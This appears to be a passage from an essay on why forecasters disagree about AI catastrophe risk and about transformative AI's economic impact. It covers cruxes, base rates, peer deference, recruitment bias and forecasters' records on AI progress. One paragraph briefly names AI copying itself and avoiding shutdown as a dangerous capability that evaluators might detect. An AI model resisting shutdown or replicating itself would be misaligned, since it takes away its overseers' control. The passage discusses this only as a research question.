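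Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. At the end of the study, the two groups' median probabilities of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%. Their medians for a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, were 40% and 30%.

Eight weeks of argument changed the two groups' estimates very little. The worried group had started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.10%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

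The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The best cruxes for worried participants were about progress in alignment research, while the best for sceptics were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power.

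AI's economic effects in the next few years were not a strong crux for either group. This project was about catastrophe, though, and those effects might matter more in a dispute about growth. A forecaster at 5% and another at 90% could each write down how much they would change their estimates if, say, firms run mostly by AI doubled their output every year until 2030. If neither would change much, further argument about current productivity figures is unlikely to help.

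### History, theory and company

The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after people reached them. Both groups were using base rates (how often similar things have happened before), so telling someone to rely on base rates doesn't tell them which history is relevant. Growth forecasts have the same problem. Two centuries of slow growth suggest a low P(TAI|AGI), while the much longer record, in which growth has sped up several times, suggests a higher one.

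The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics distrusted such arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous AI would change their minds. Distrust of theory is less useful for estimating P(TAI|AGI) than for forecasting next year's elections, because even a forecast of ordinary growth depends on the theory that machines able to do human work would affect growth much as earlier machines did.

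People also defer to those around them. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is more likely to reflect trust in the peers' evidence than a wish to conform. Either way, 20 similar estimates from one community may contain little more information than two or three. In the XPT, 42% of the domain experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Deferring to others can change an estimate a lot. Snodin's own reasoning gave 43%, while his final forecast, which relied mostly on other people's views, implied 86%.

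Recruitment can widen or hide a disagreement. The Institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, and found the worried ones through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. The gap between them therefore doesn't measure how far apart typical experts are. In the growth survey, recruitment may have hidden disagreement instead. Bayesian Investor points out that the researchers listed 2,209 people in the AI industry but only 30 took part. He suspects that those who saw the least impact from AI were the most willing to take time off work. That is plausible, but nobody knows what the other 2,179 would have said.

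### Forecasters' records on AI

Superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and by more than experts did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers three XPT questions on AI benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and one on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, a result to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

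An earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, from 2021 to 2023, had much the same result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin, and still did so in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters almost agreed about the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. A model had already passed three hours before the survey closed in May.

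This record is a good reason to distrust late dates for AGI, but P(TAI|AGI) already assumes that AGI exists. Forecasts of how quickly technology spreads are more relevant, and their record is mixed. XPT participants were much too optimistic about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Superforecasters expected the machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI tests but worse on the deployment of physical equipment.

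AI has spread commercially faster than even enthusiasts expected. Epoch AI examined forecasts for 2025 made by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were close on most benchmarks, but their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The revenue figure is some evidence against very slow adoption, but AI revenue can double several times before it is large enough to affect the growth of the whole economy.

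Accuracy on short-range questions does not show who is right about the long run either. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend, did better than individual forecasters. These rules help little with estimating P(TAI|AGI), because AI abilities are improving rapidly while the rate of economic growth is nearly constant, and the dispute is about whether improvements in AI will change that rate.

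AI systems may eventually provide another estimate. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that they have probably matched skilled human forecasters on one benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professionals were still ahead of the ten best AI forecasters, but the gap was far too small to rule out chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI was significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters. An AI forecast of P(TAI|AGI) would therefore be weak evidence for choosing between estimates of 5% and 90%.
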